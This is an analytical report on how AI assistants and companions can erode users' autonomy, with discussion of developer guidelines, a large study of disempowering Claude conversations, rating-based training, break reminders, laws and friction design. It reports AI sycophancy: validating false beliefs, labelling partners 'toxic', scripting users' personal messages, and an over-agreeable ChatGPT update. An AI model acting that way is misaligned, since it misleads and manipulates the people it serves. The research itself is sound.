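Harm that builds up over many messages is even harder to limit. A month of messages might keep her at home even if no single message would. If the companion quantilizes each message separately, a particular sequence of ten messages can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as before, which makes the limit useless against harm that depends on the whole sequence. The companion could restore the tenfold limit by quantilizing over plans for the entire month, but its makers would then need a trustworthy base distribution of month-long plans, and nobody has much experience of what a good one looks like.

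### What developers have written down

No major developer appears to have announced that it uses quantilizers in a consumer assistant, but developers have published guidance on how much people should rely on their systems and how long they should spend with them.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character it wants them to have. The constitution tells Claude not to be sycophantic or to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. If the person has said they want to improve their own skills, Claude should take that into account. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing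 that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

Under this standard, the student's assistant can keep doing her gig invoices for years. Her songs are different, because she has said she wants to write better ones. Evenings spent talking to the assistant are harder to classify. She might endorse them in November, when she knows nobody in the city, and regret them by spring. The assistant also has to guess what she would think on reflection, and long reliance on it may have changed that.

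Askell and colleagues think unhelpfulness has a downside in most cases, even when it is justified, and want Claude to treat people as adults who can decide what is good for them. Yet some of their examples of good help involve doing less than Claude could. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but need not fix them. If a user wants an essay to flow better, Claude should not rewrite the content.

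Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. They also hope people will leave conversations with Claude feeling better off. That hope is part of the designers' purpose, but it would become a mood target like the one in the companion example if Anthropic scored responses by how much better people said they felt at the end of a conversation.

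OpenAI takes a similar position on attention. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and it expects satisfied users to subscribe. Return visits are a poor guide to the student's friendships, because OpenAI's count would be the same whether she opened the app every evening for help writing songs or because she had nobody else to talk to.

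OpenAI describes a clearer form of restraint for personal decisions. It says that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons, but leave the decision to the user.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the company's public description of how its models should behave. It mentions a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out training ChatGPT to prolong conversations for their own sake, but OpenAI still has to judge which time is beneficial. According to the post, OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow instructions within a framework of rules and defaults.

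These documents describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. It also lists reasons why training may not produce the intended behaviour, including that models may give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios for checking compliance and reports that newer models do better on them. Such tests can show whether a model declines to make someone's decision for them, but not whether that person ends up with more control over their own life.

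### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. This has little to do with empowerment measured in bits. A student could have eight places to go on a Thursday and still be disempowered in this sense if the assistant had wrongly persuaded her that the people at seven of them despised her.

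Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss might matter more to a songwriter who could no longer find a chord on her own, because writing songs is one of the things she values.

A person's deeper values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also checked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as expressions of regret. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. To protect privacy, the researchers grouped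 AI-written descriptions of similar conversations and worked from summaries of the groups.

| What is distorted | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant validates questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or makes up information | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it | None found |
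| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the most common kind.

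Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about personal life. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Since software made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, an overall average obscures the higher rates in personal conversations. A developer who wanted to protect friendships would have to look at the rate for relationships and lifestyle separately.

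The summaries of conversations about relationships describe messages similar to those an assistant might send in the student's name. In one group, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, often over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Users seemed to send the messages with few or no changes and came straight back for the next one. In about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, and some felt that "it wasn't me".

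These users had asked for the messages, so an assistant that waits to be asked would also have written them. A restrained assistant would have done less than they asked, perhaps by asking what they wanted the other person to know or suggesting that they write a first draft themselves.

Other conversations went wrong because Claude agreed too readily. Outright invention was much less common than flattering agreement, which was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. In most of these flattering conversations, users built on what Claude had validated, and the potential for distortion grew as they went on. When users asked for moral verdicts, Claude labelled their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users rarely disagreed.

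Both the potential for disempowerment and the signs that it had happened were generally more common among people who were more vulnerable, more attached to the assistant, more dependent on it or more inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues argue that safety should come before any concern about empowerment in a crisis, and they don't conclude that an assistant should hold back from everyone in distress.

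The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. Most of their evidence came from one week of conversations with one company's product, and that company's own model rated them. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they could not follow anyone over time or tell whether a user acted on advice unless the user said so. They think the rates of actual disempowerment are probably underestimates, because people who regret something often do not come back to tell the chatbot, but their summaries also did not always match the conversations exactly.

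The trend over time is even less certain. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people who gave ratings may have changed too. For instance, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have given ratings to complain about technical failures.

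### Why training on ratings works against restraint

Sharma and colleagues used the same sample to study the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave Claude. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, and this held across subjects.

This does not prove that people prefer disempowering replies. Someone who enjoys a long conversation about her spiritual gifts might have rated it highly even if Claude had been more sceptical. But if users had noticed and disliked the distortion, the ratings should have been lower.

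Conversations scored well below average when there were signs that users had reason for regret, because they had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average, presumably because the users did not realise the beliefs were false. Asking for ratings a few weeks later might therefore correct for messages that people wished they hadn't sent, but it would do less for people who still held a false belief, such as that their colleagues were spying on them.

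Developers often train a preference model to predict which of two responses raters will choose, and then use its scores to train the assistant. Suppose the student asks for a message to someone she met at the club. One response is a finished message, and the other asks what she wants to say. If raters choose the finished message 60 per cent of the time, a standard preference model scores it higher by

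ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

Training then multiplies the odds that the assistant writes the message by e^(0.41/β), where β controls how strongly the developers hold the assistant to its earlier behaviour. An assistant that used to write the message half the time will write it 60 per cent of the time if β = 1, and about 98 per cent of the time if β = 0.1. So even if only a modest majority of raters prefer the message, the assistant can end up writing it almost every time, and users who preferred the question will hardly ever get it.

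This process discourages restraint because its drawbacks appear before its benefits. The student sees immediately that she has no message to send, but any improvement in how she talks to people comes long after the rating. Developers can add other signals that favour restraint, such as scores based on a written constitution, but these have to outweigh raters' preferences.

OpenAI ran into a related problem in 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. It withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback, and is trying to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. Its announcement of these changes doesn't give enough detail to show whether the new measures reward an assistant for holding back.

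Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the preference model choose among the answers. Giving it more answers to choose from did not much change how often it picked disempowering ones. So a preference model need not be as bad as raw ratings would suggest, but this one did not encourage restraint either.

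Choosing the best of 32 answers is also fairly weak selection. Like a quantilizer with q = 1/32, it can make an answer at most 32 times as likely as before, while full training can increase the likelihood by more. The prompts were deliberately unrealistic. The AI judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on nearly identical answers, which would have made a real effect harder to detect.

### Reminders, limits and endings

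Many products now have features meant to keep people from relying on them too much. Almost all of the published evidence about these features concerns what the system does, rather than what people do or how their lives go.

| Feature | Introduced | Evidence of an effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions | August 2025 | Apparently none published |
| Training ChatGPT to point emotionally reliant users to other people | October 2025 | Fewer undesired responses in OpenAI's own tests |
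| No open-ended chat for under-18s on Character.AI | November 2025 | Apparently none published |

ChatGPT's break reminder is a small window telling users that they have been chatting for a while and asking if it's a good time for a break. They can press "Keep chatting" or a button to confirm that the reminder was helpful. In a later post on protections for teenagers, OpenAI describes the reminders as a way to keep time with ChatGPT "intentional and balanced". To test this, the company could show the reminders to a random half of users and compare how long both groups stay and what they do afterwards. Shorter sessions alone would not show whether people went out or just opened another app.

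A reminder also responds to the length of a session, which is the wrong trigger for many purposes. It would interrupt the student after a long and happy evening of songwriting, but she might never see it if she asked for one scripted message after another in short sessions through the day.

Some developers have also tried to direct users to other people. OpenAI worked with mental health experts to train ChatGPT's default model to guide users in distress to friends, family or professionals where appropriate. According to Search Engine Journal, this training included recognising "emotional reliance", which OpenAI defines as signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The company reported that the version it released on 3 October 2025 gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. These figures come from its own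 evaluations and from clinicians' reviews of responses, so they are evidence that the model's advice changed, but they don't measure whether users contacted anyone.

Advice alone may not be enough. Among the most dependent users that Sharma and colleagues describe, some avoided other sources of support even though Claude recommended them, and others dismissed therapy or family as useless. About a quarter of the users with moderate or severe dependence had no working support, because they had none, had fallen out with the people who might have provided it, or had rejected it. Telling someone in that position to talk to a friend doesn't give them an opportunity to do so. A list of places to meet people might be more useful, though nobody seems to have tested that on dependent users.

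Time limits are stricter because users can't dismiss them with a tap. Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional and user-made characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over the following weeks and ended them by 25 November. The company was facing lawsuits from families who said its characters had harmed their children. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

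The Character.AI policy stops a teenager from spending the evening with a character on that service if the company identifies her age correctly. She might then see more of her friends, but she might also go to a rival service, play games, or become lonelier. The company has the data to find out part of this, but it cannot see most of what its former users do.

Limits can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. In the disempowerment study, dependent users showed distress about message limits and about losing their conversations. Some kept coming back even though they had said they meant to manage alone. People who depend on an AI companion may need to be weaned off it, and Character.AI gave teenagers a few weeks at most as it lowered their limit.

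Knox and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They look closely at four traits that could harm people:

- Relationships with companions have no natural endpoint. Human friends move away, marry or lose interest, but a companion stays available for as long as the company runs it.
- The company can withdraw or change the product, so a relationship may end suddenly for reasons that have nothing to do with either party.
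- A companion may behave as if it were anxious about being abandoned.
- It may make people feel protective, so that they put its apparent needs ahead of their own.

Knox and colleagues trace each trait back to possible causes, such as training that rewards the wrong thing, and forward to possible harms, such as less autonomy or worse relationships with people. They present these links as hypotheses to test. Their analysis still explains why ending a session differs from ending a relationship. A two-hour limit gets the student off her phone at ten o'clock, but the companion is there again the next evening. If it tells her how much it missed her, she may feel guilty about going to the club. A designer could leave out the expressions of longing without limiting her time.

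The list also shows a conflict between two remedies. Shutting down a harmful companion gives it an endpoint, but with the abruptness that Knox and colleagues warn about. A gentler design might let the user choose an end date at the beginning, or have the companion gradually take up less of her evenings as she gets to know people. The second option would require the companion to track her friendships, which would bring back the measurement problems that restraint was supposed to avoid.

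Parents can set some limits for their children. In 2025, OpenAI announced controls that let parents link their account to the account of a child aged 13 or over, turn off features such as memory, and be notified if ChatGPT detects acute distress. Adults could set limits for themselves, which also largely avoids the question of whether restraint wrongs the user. An adult could ask the assistant to refuse to write personal messages for her, much as a student can switch on a learning mode that holds back answers.

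### Legal duties

Several governments require some of these features. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The law does not limit how long anyone can use a companion.

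California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, its companion chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but the law does not require them to measure whether the break reminders had any effect.

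A three-hour interval is also long. Under the New York law, the student could spend two and a half hours with a companion every evening, more than 17 hours a week, without getting a repeat notice. The disclosures may prevent people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but many users already know it isn't one and are attached to it anyway.

China's rules on AI services that imitate human interaction have been in force since July 2026. The draft the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than either American law. It called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and required emotional companions to let people leave easily when they asked to stop. It would also have prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction or to create addiction and dependence.

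The ban on certain design goals is closer to the conditions view than any timer is, because it concerns what a company builds a companion to do. But it would miss companions that discourage friendships without anyone intending it. A companion trained on nightly ratings might learn to replace its users' friends, and its developer could still honestly say that this was never the goal. To catch such cases, a regulator would have to look at what the developer rewarded in training and what happened to users, as well as the stated purpose.

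## Friction: leaving effort in on purpose

Friction is effort or delay that designers leave in on purpose. A break reminder is a mild form of it, because it makes a user stop for a moment and decide whether to carry on. Restraint means that the assistant does less, but friction also gives the user more to do, so its value depends on whether the extra effort is worthwhile.

### What friction is for

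Much of the research on friction concerns phones and social media, where designers use it to interrupt a habit. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews earlier designs such as goal reminders, lockouts and delayed access, which reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. If the student opens her AI companion every evening without thinking, a ten-second wait might give her time to remember the chess club. The wait works if she makes a decision, even if she decides to stay in.

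Friction can also make a person think before she accepts an answer. A program might ask her to write her own answer before it shows one. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate version in which several AI models openly disagree and the user has to judge between them, but they have not tested it with users. Chen and Gero cite earlier evidence that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI and still be unpopular.

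A designer can also leave a result unfinished so that the person has something to do. A songwriting assistant might suggest three lines of a verse and leave the fourth to the songwriter. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, call this "generative friction". It is meant to get people to ask what they can make from the output, whereas a safety check gets them to ask whether they should accept it.

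One design feature can serve several of these purposes. If an assistant hides its answer for a minute, the delay might break a user's habit of asking, or it might give the user time to find their own answer. A designer who hasn't decided which of these effects they want can't tell whether the delay worked.

### Effort inside the good and effort in front of it

If an assistant took over practising a song, the student would lose part of what she values about music. Having it convert her recording to the file format a venue wants would save her an hour on a task she does only to get the gig. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish the effort of using cluttered or slow interfaces, which wastes attention, from effort that makes people analyse what they read.

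Which effort to leave in depends on the person, since some musicians love editing sound files. The designer could ask the user whether she would be content to be handed the finished result. She would be content with the edited file but not with the song. The designer could also ask what she wants to be able to do without help. Moving chords into another key is tedious, but if her bandmates often change key during rehearsals, she needs to be able to do it herself.

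Her behaviour is harder to interpret. If she always takes the shortcut, she may not care about the effort, or she may be tired and regret it later. It would help to let her try a task with and without the shortcut and ask her about it a few weeks afterwards. Even then, a beginner may not know which effort matters. She might leave adding fractions to a calculator, for example, without knowing that students who can't do it by hand will struggle with algebra.

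### What people do after getting answers on demand

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three randomised experiments, two of which used fractions. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online research platform. In each experiment, some participants could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar while working through a series of problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

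| | Fractions | Fractions again, with a pretest | Reading comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People recruited | 354 | 667 | 201 |
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Problems with AI available | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Solved alone afterwards, AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved alone afterwards, control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Difference in standard deviations | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
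| Skipped afterwards, AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped afterwards, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass this filter by using the AI's answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group may have kept more people who were weak at fractions. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before the AI was available. It also gave the control group a sidebar with old solutions, which was removed when the AI was. The loss in performance was less than half as large as in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.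 Skipping did increase in the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer that took less than five seconds as a skip.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they mainly used it to get answers. These people solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the control group. The groups had done about equally well in the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

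Some of the loss may just be missed practice, because the control group had worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems on their own before the test. Missed practice would matter to anyone learning the guitar, but saying that AI reduces practice is a weaker claim than saying it makes people less willing to try. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use.

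Access to AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it, and allowed some of them to use AI. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the other students. More students in the AI group broke the rules during that test, and excluding rule-breakers reduced the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group still scored 3.9 percentage points higher, although the evidence for this smaller difference is weaker (p = 0.068).

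The two sets of results are compatible. Most of the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments could already add simple fractions, so the AI mainly saved them effort. The undergraduates were learning something new and most often asked the AI to explain it. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Those who used the AI only to do the work for them got much better marks for their essays on the day, but their advantage had disappeared a week later when they wrote without it. There were probably fewer than ten of them, so this is weak evidence.

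Contractor and Reyes found stronger evidence in six experiments by other researchers. These experiments steered learners to use the same AI tool in different ways, such as by withholding answers or requiring notes. The steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments and made no clear difference in the other two.

### Friction in every exchange

Most such experiments test one technique at a time, but in August 2026 Chen and Gero compared six frictions that a chatbot could apply to every exchange. Each of 24 people wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on set topics such as nuclear power: one with each friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. They then rated how strongly the writing felt like their own.

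| Condition | What the writer had to do | Ownership (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | Ask | 2.00 |
| Blurred reply | Hold down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys to read it | 3.00 |
| Own answer first | Draft an answer before the chatbot replied | 3.04 |
| Timed reply | Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| One sentence | Build the paragraph from one-sentence replies | 3.38 |
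| Long prompt | Write at least 20 words to get about half as many back | 3.92 |
| Questions only | Work out the answer from the chatbot's questions | 4.25 |
| No AI | Write alone | 4.71 |

Every friction increased ownership but also took more time and felt like more work than the ordinary chatbot. When participants later tried to reproduce what they had written, recall averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 for the chatbot that only asked questions, and 0.88 for writing alone. Drafting an answer first was the only friction that did not clearly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that, after giving their opinion at the start, participants could adopt the chatbot's complete version without reading it closely. If so, making people think at the beginning is not enough to keep them involved.

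On average, people who wrote without AI finished faster, felt more ownership and remembered more than people who used AI with any of the six frictions. For a short opinion piece, it may be better to write without the chatbot than to make it harder to use. Friction makes more sense when the AI can provide something the person lacks, such as facts or an explanation of a difficult chord.

The same friction helped some participants and obstructed others. One found that the questions gave directions for thinking, while another had already chosen an argument and only wanted facts to support it. The timed reply left one participant preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". To meet the long-prompt requirement, one participant added strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. When Chen and Gero asked participants to design their own chatbot, many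 wanted one that could switch between questions and direct help.

### Output that arrives unfinished

Kocaballi and colleagues watched six designers use an AI tool to come up with products for students. Each designer spent seven minutes with normal output, then seven with every second word hidden, seven with words that appeared slowly one by one, and seven with cryptic metaphors in place of clear ideas.

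Some of them used the gaps well, picking out keywords from the broken text and thinking of their own ideas while they waited. One saw a labyrinth in a metaphor, thought of a maze and came up with a game app. Another designer found that the metaphors reversed the usual roles because she had to do the thinking, and she produced more ideas with them than in any other condition. But two of the six disliked the friction throughout. One wanted the tool to supply ideas so she could move on, and the other gave up on the metaphors because interpreting them took too much mental effort.

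A study of six people can show that such reactions occur and suggest what designers might do with unfinished output, but it can't show how common the reactions are or whether the friction led to better products. The conditions always came in the same order, so the designer who gave up on the metaphors may have done so because they were tired by then.

Kocaballi and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each person tolerated ambiguity, which they judged from interviews beforehand. Other explanations fit just as well. For example, both designers who resisted were working professionals, and none of the three students resisted, so the habit of working to deadlines might be the reason. The researchers also suggest that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. This is plausible, but the evidence here is largely one designer who had copied the AI's text word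 for word.

### Learning modes

Learning modes are probably the most widely available form of friction in AI assistants. They make an assistant ask questions and give hints instead of answering straight away. Anthropic introduced one for Claude in April 2025, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer step by step*. ChatGPT's study mode followed in July, and Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning.

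OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that the company created the mode by writing special instructions for its existing model, with help from teachers and scientists. This let OpenAI change the mode quickly in response to feedback, but it also led to some mistakes and inconsistent behaviour. The mode adjusts its questions to students' level and uses quizzes to check what they know. Students can turn it off mid-conversation, so they decide how long the friction lasts.

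*Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (October 2025) noted that researchers had not yet evaluated these modes systematically in live classrooms. A randomised trial in Sierra Leone has since tested Guided Learning with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms (Google & Fab AI, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). The students came from 12 schools in one district (Ghahramani, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, 2026). The team asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Students in these classes ended up 0.258 standard deviations ahead in mathematics (p = 0.029).

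The team registered its plans before the trial, which makes the result more credible, but Google makes the product and co-wrote the report. The trial compared classes with and without Guided Learning, so the gain could come from the explanations, the computers or the novelty as much as from the friction. To isolate the effect of the friction, a trial would also need a group that used an ordinary chatbot.

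Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, included such a group in a trial at a Turkish high school. The trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. During four 90-minute sessions, some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot interface. Others used an AI tutor with safeguards, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints without revealing the answer. A control group had only notes and textbooks.

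*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than a control group that used a textbook without AI, and students with the tutor did 127 per cent better. When they later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than the control group. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* notes that its users did no better on the test than the control group.

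Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. A current model would probably be a better tutor, but it would also be a more reliable source of answers to copy. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern of good assisted work and worse unaided work with the newer GPT-5.

### Songs, messages and friends

Friction is easier to evaluate in learning because a later test can show whether the effort helped. There is no comparable test for a song or a friendship, and none of these experiments measured either.

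In *Agency Among Agents*, Liu and Almeda (2025) argue that slow, deliberate effort can itself create meaning. They tried to capture the mood of a song they liked with an image generator. When they entered only the lyrics, the picture showed the things the lyrics mentioned but missed the feeling. They then browsed for images, arranged them by hand on a board and wrote short notes about what the images meant to them. The board felt deeply personal, and when they gave it to the generator with their notes, the new picture also suited them better. Their evidence is their own experience, not a study of users. Someone who only needed a playlist cover might have preferred the first picture.

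Effort does not automatically make an activity more satisfying. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment rated the task 11 per cent more enjoyable when they could use AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

For friendship, it matters where the effort goes. If the student's assistant offers a few questions about a friend and leaves the birthday message to her, the friend gets something she thought about and wrote. If it makes her hold down four keys while it writes the message, she still makes an effort, but none of it goes into what the friend receives. A designer should therefore leave effort in the message and remove it from, say, finding the last bus home. Finding a date when four people are free is a harder case, because it is a nuisance, but for some groups the messages about it are how they stay in touch. In games, players have already chosen their obstacles,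 so a designer mostly needs to leave those obstacles alone.

The persistence experiments raise the worry that, if instant answers make people give up sooner, the harm might spread to anything that requires patience, such as returning to a club after an awkward first evening. But the experiments didn't test situations like that, and skipping a fraction problem is very different from giving up on a possible friend.

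### Who bears the cost, and who switches it off

Friction burdens some people much more than others. Someone who types with one hand could not use Chen and Gero's blurred reply, and one participant in their study had to miss that condition because of a keyboard problem. A slow reader would need to unlock the timed reply repeatedly. The long-prompt requirement more than doubled the average time for a paragraph, from 3.15 to 6.56 minutes. The student can spare the extra three minutes on a free evening, but her flatmate, who works late shifts, may not be able to.

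For such people, keeping the interface easy and leaving the effort in the content is better than removing all friction. Liu and colleagues warn that students with fewer academic resources may suffer most if AI erodes their skills. A chatbot can ask a useful question in large print or aloud, and let the user answer by voice. It should also give her a plain answer when the task is only a chore.

But if people can switch friction off, many will. Liu and colleagues expect features such as question-asking AI to help only "at the margins", because direct answers remain so tempting. Kocaballi and colleagues nonetheless want designers to let people opt out, because they expect friction that can't be turned off to drive users away. A compromise is to let users commit to friction for a set time. The student, for example, could ask to get only hints about her songs until Sunday and still get direct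 answers about everything else. This would help people who want to resist asking for direct answers, but not those who see no reason to.

Friction can also give a company an excuse for a worse product. One-sentence replies cost less to generate than full ones, and an overloaded service is slow even if nobody designed it to be. A company could describe either as encouragement to think. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend telling users what a friction is for, but a company could give the same explanation for a cost-cutting measure. Users would have more reason to trust the company if they could get the full answer at no extra charge, since a company that charges to remove friction profits from making it unpleasant. The company could also publish a comparison between the version with friction and its ordinary product, including how people do afterwards on their own.

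## Authorship and ownership in AI writing and creative tools

Chen and Gero judged their frictions partly by how strongly people felt the writing was their own. That feeling is only one of the things people mean when they call a work theirs, and an interface can change it without changing the others.

### Four senses of authorship

A person can be the author of a work in at least four senses:

- Choice: she decided what the work contains and how it puts it.
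- Psychological ownership: she feels that the work is her own, whatever the law or the facts of its making.
- Credit: other people regard her as its maker.
- Answerability: she has to stand by it and take the blame if something is wrong with it.

The four usually go together in a handwritten letter, but AI makes it easy to separate them. Suppose three people write with an assistant. The student writes a speech for her bandmate's wedding, a member of her songwriting group writes a novel, and her flatmate writes an apology to his friend Sam for missing his birthday.

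| | Wedding speech | Co-written novel | Apology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How they make it | She supplies three stories about the couple, and the assistant writes the speech | The novelist plans the plot, the assistant drafts chapters, and she revises them | He types "say sorry to Sam for missing his birthday" and sends the result |
| Choice | The stories are hers, but not the jokes | The plot and revisions are hers, but not many of the sentences | He chose only to apologise |
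| Feeling | Perhaps strong, because the memories are hers | Perhaps strong for the plot and weak for the prose | Probably weak |
| Credit | The guests give her all of it | Her name is on the cover, perhaps with a note about AI | Sam gives him all of it |
| Answerability | She answers for a joke that hurts the bride | She answers for a passage that copies another book | He answers for any promise in the message |

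Who wrote the words matters more for some texts than for others. Sam wants to know whether his friend understands what he did wrong, and he can learn very little about that from a message the assistant worded from a one-line request. The wedding guests want to hear from someone who knows the couple, so a few borrowed jokes do less harm. Readers may enjoy the novel whoever wrote the sentences, but if the novelist loves writing sentences, she has given up the part she enjoys most. A gig invoice only needs someone who is answerable for it.

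Other people also care more about authorship in personal texts. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, studied how people judge someone who hands a task to AI. The six studies had nearly 4,000 UK participants, according to the University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. Participants often thought worse of people who used AI, and the effect was strongest for texts such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They saw people who used it for personal messages as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy.

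Those participants knew about the AI, but Sam doesn't. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), which examines AI in romantic messages, calls this a "covert triad", a conversation between two people with a third participant that one of them doesn't know about. If Sam never finds out, the flatmate keeps his reputation, but Sam is still wrong about how much thought went into the message.

### Psychological ownership and the AI ghostwriter effect

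According to the theory summarised in *Vibe Interventions* (2026), psychological ownership can come from controlling a thing, knowing it closely and investing oneself in it. Users of a writing assistant in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) mostly explained ownership in more everyday terms, saying that the text contained their own ideas, that they had done the writing, or that they were proud of it. The wedding speech could easily contain the speaker's own ideas even if the speaker didn't write it.

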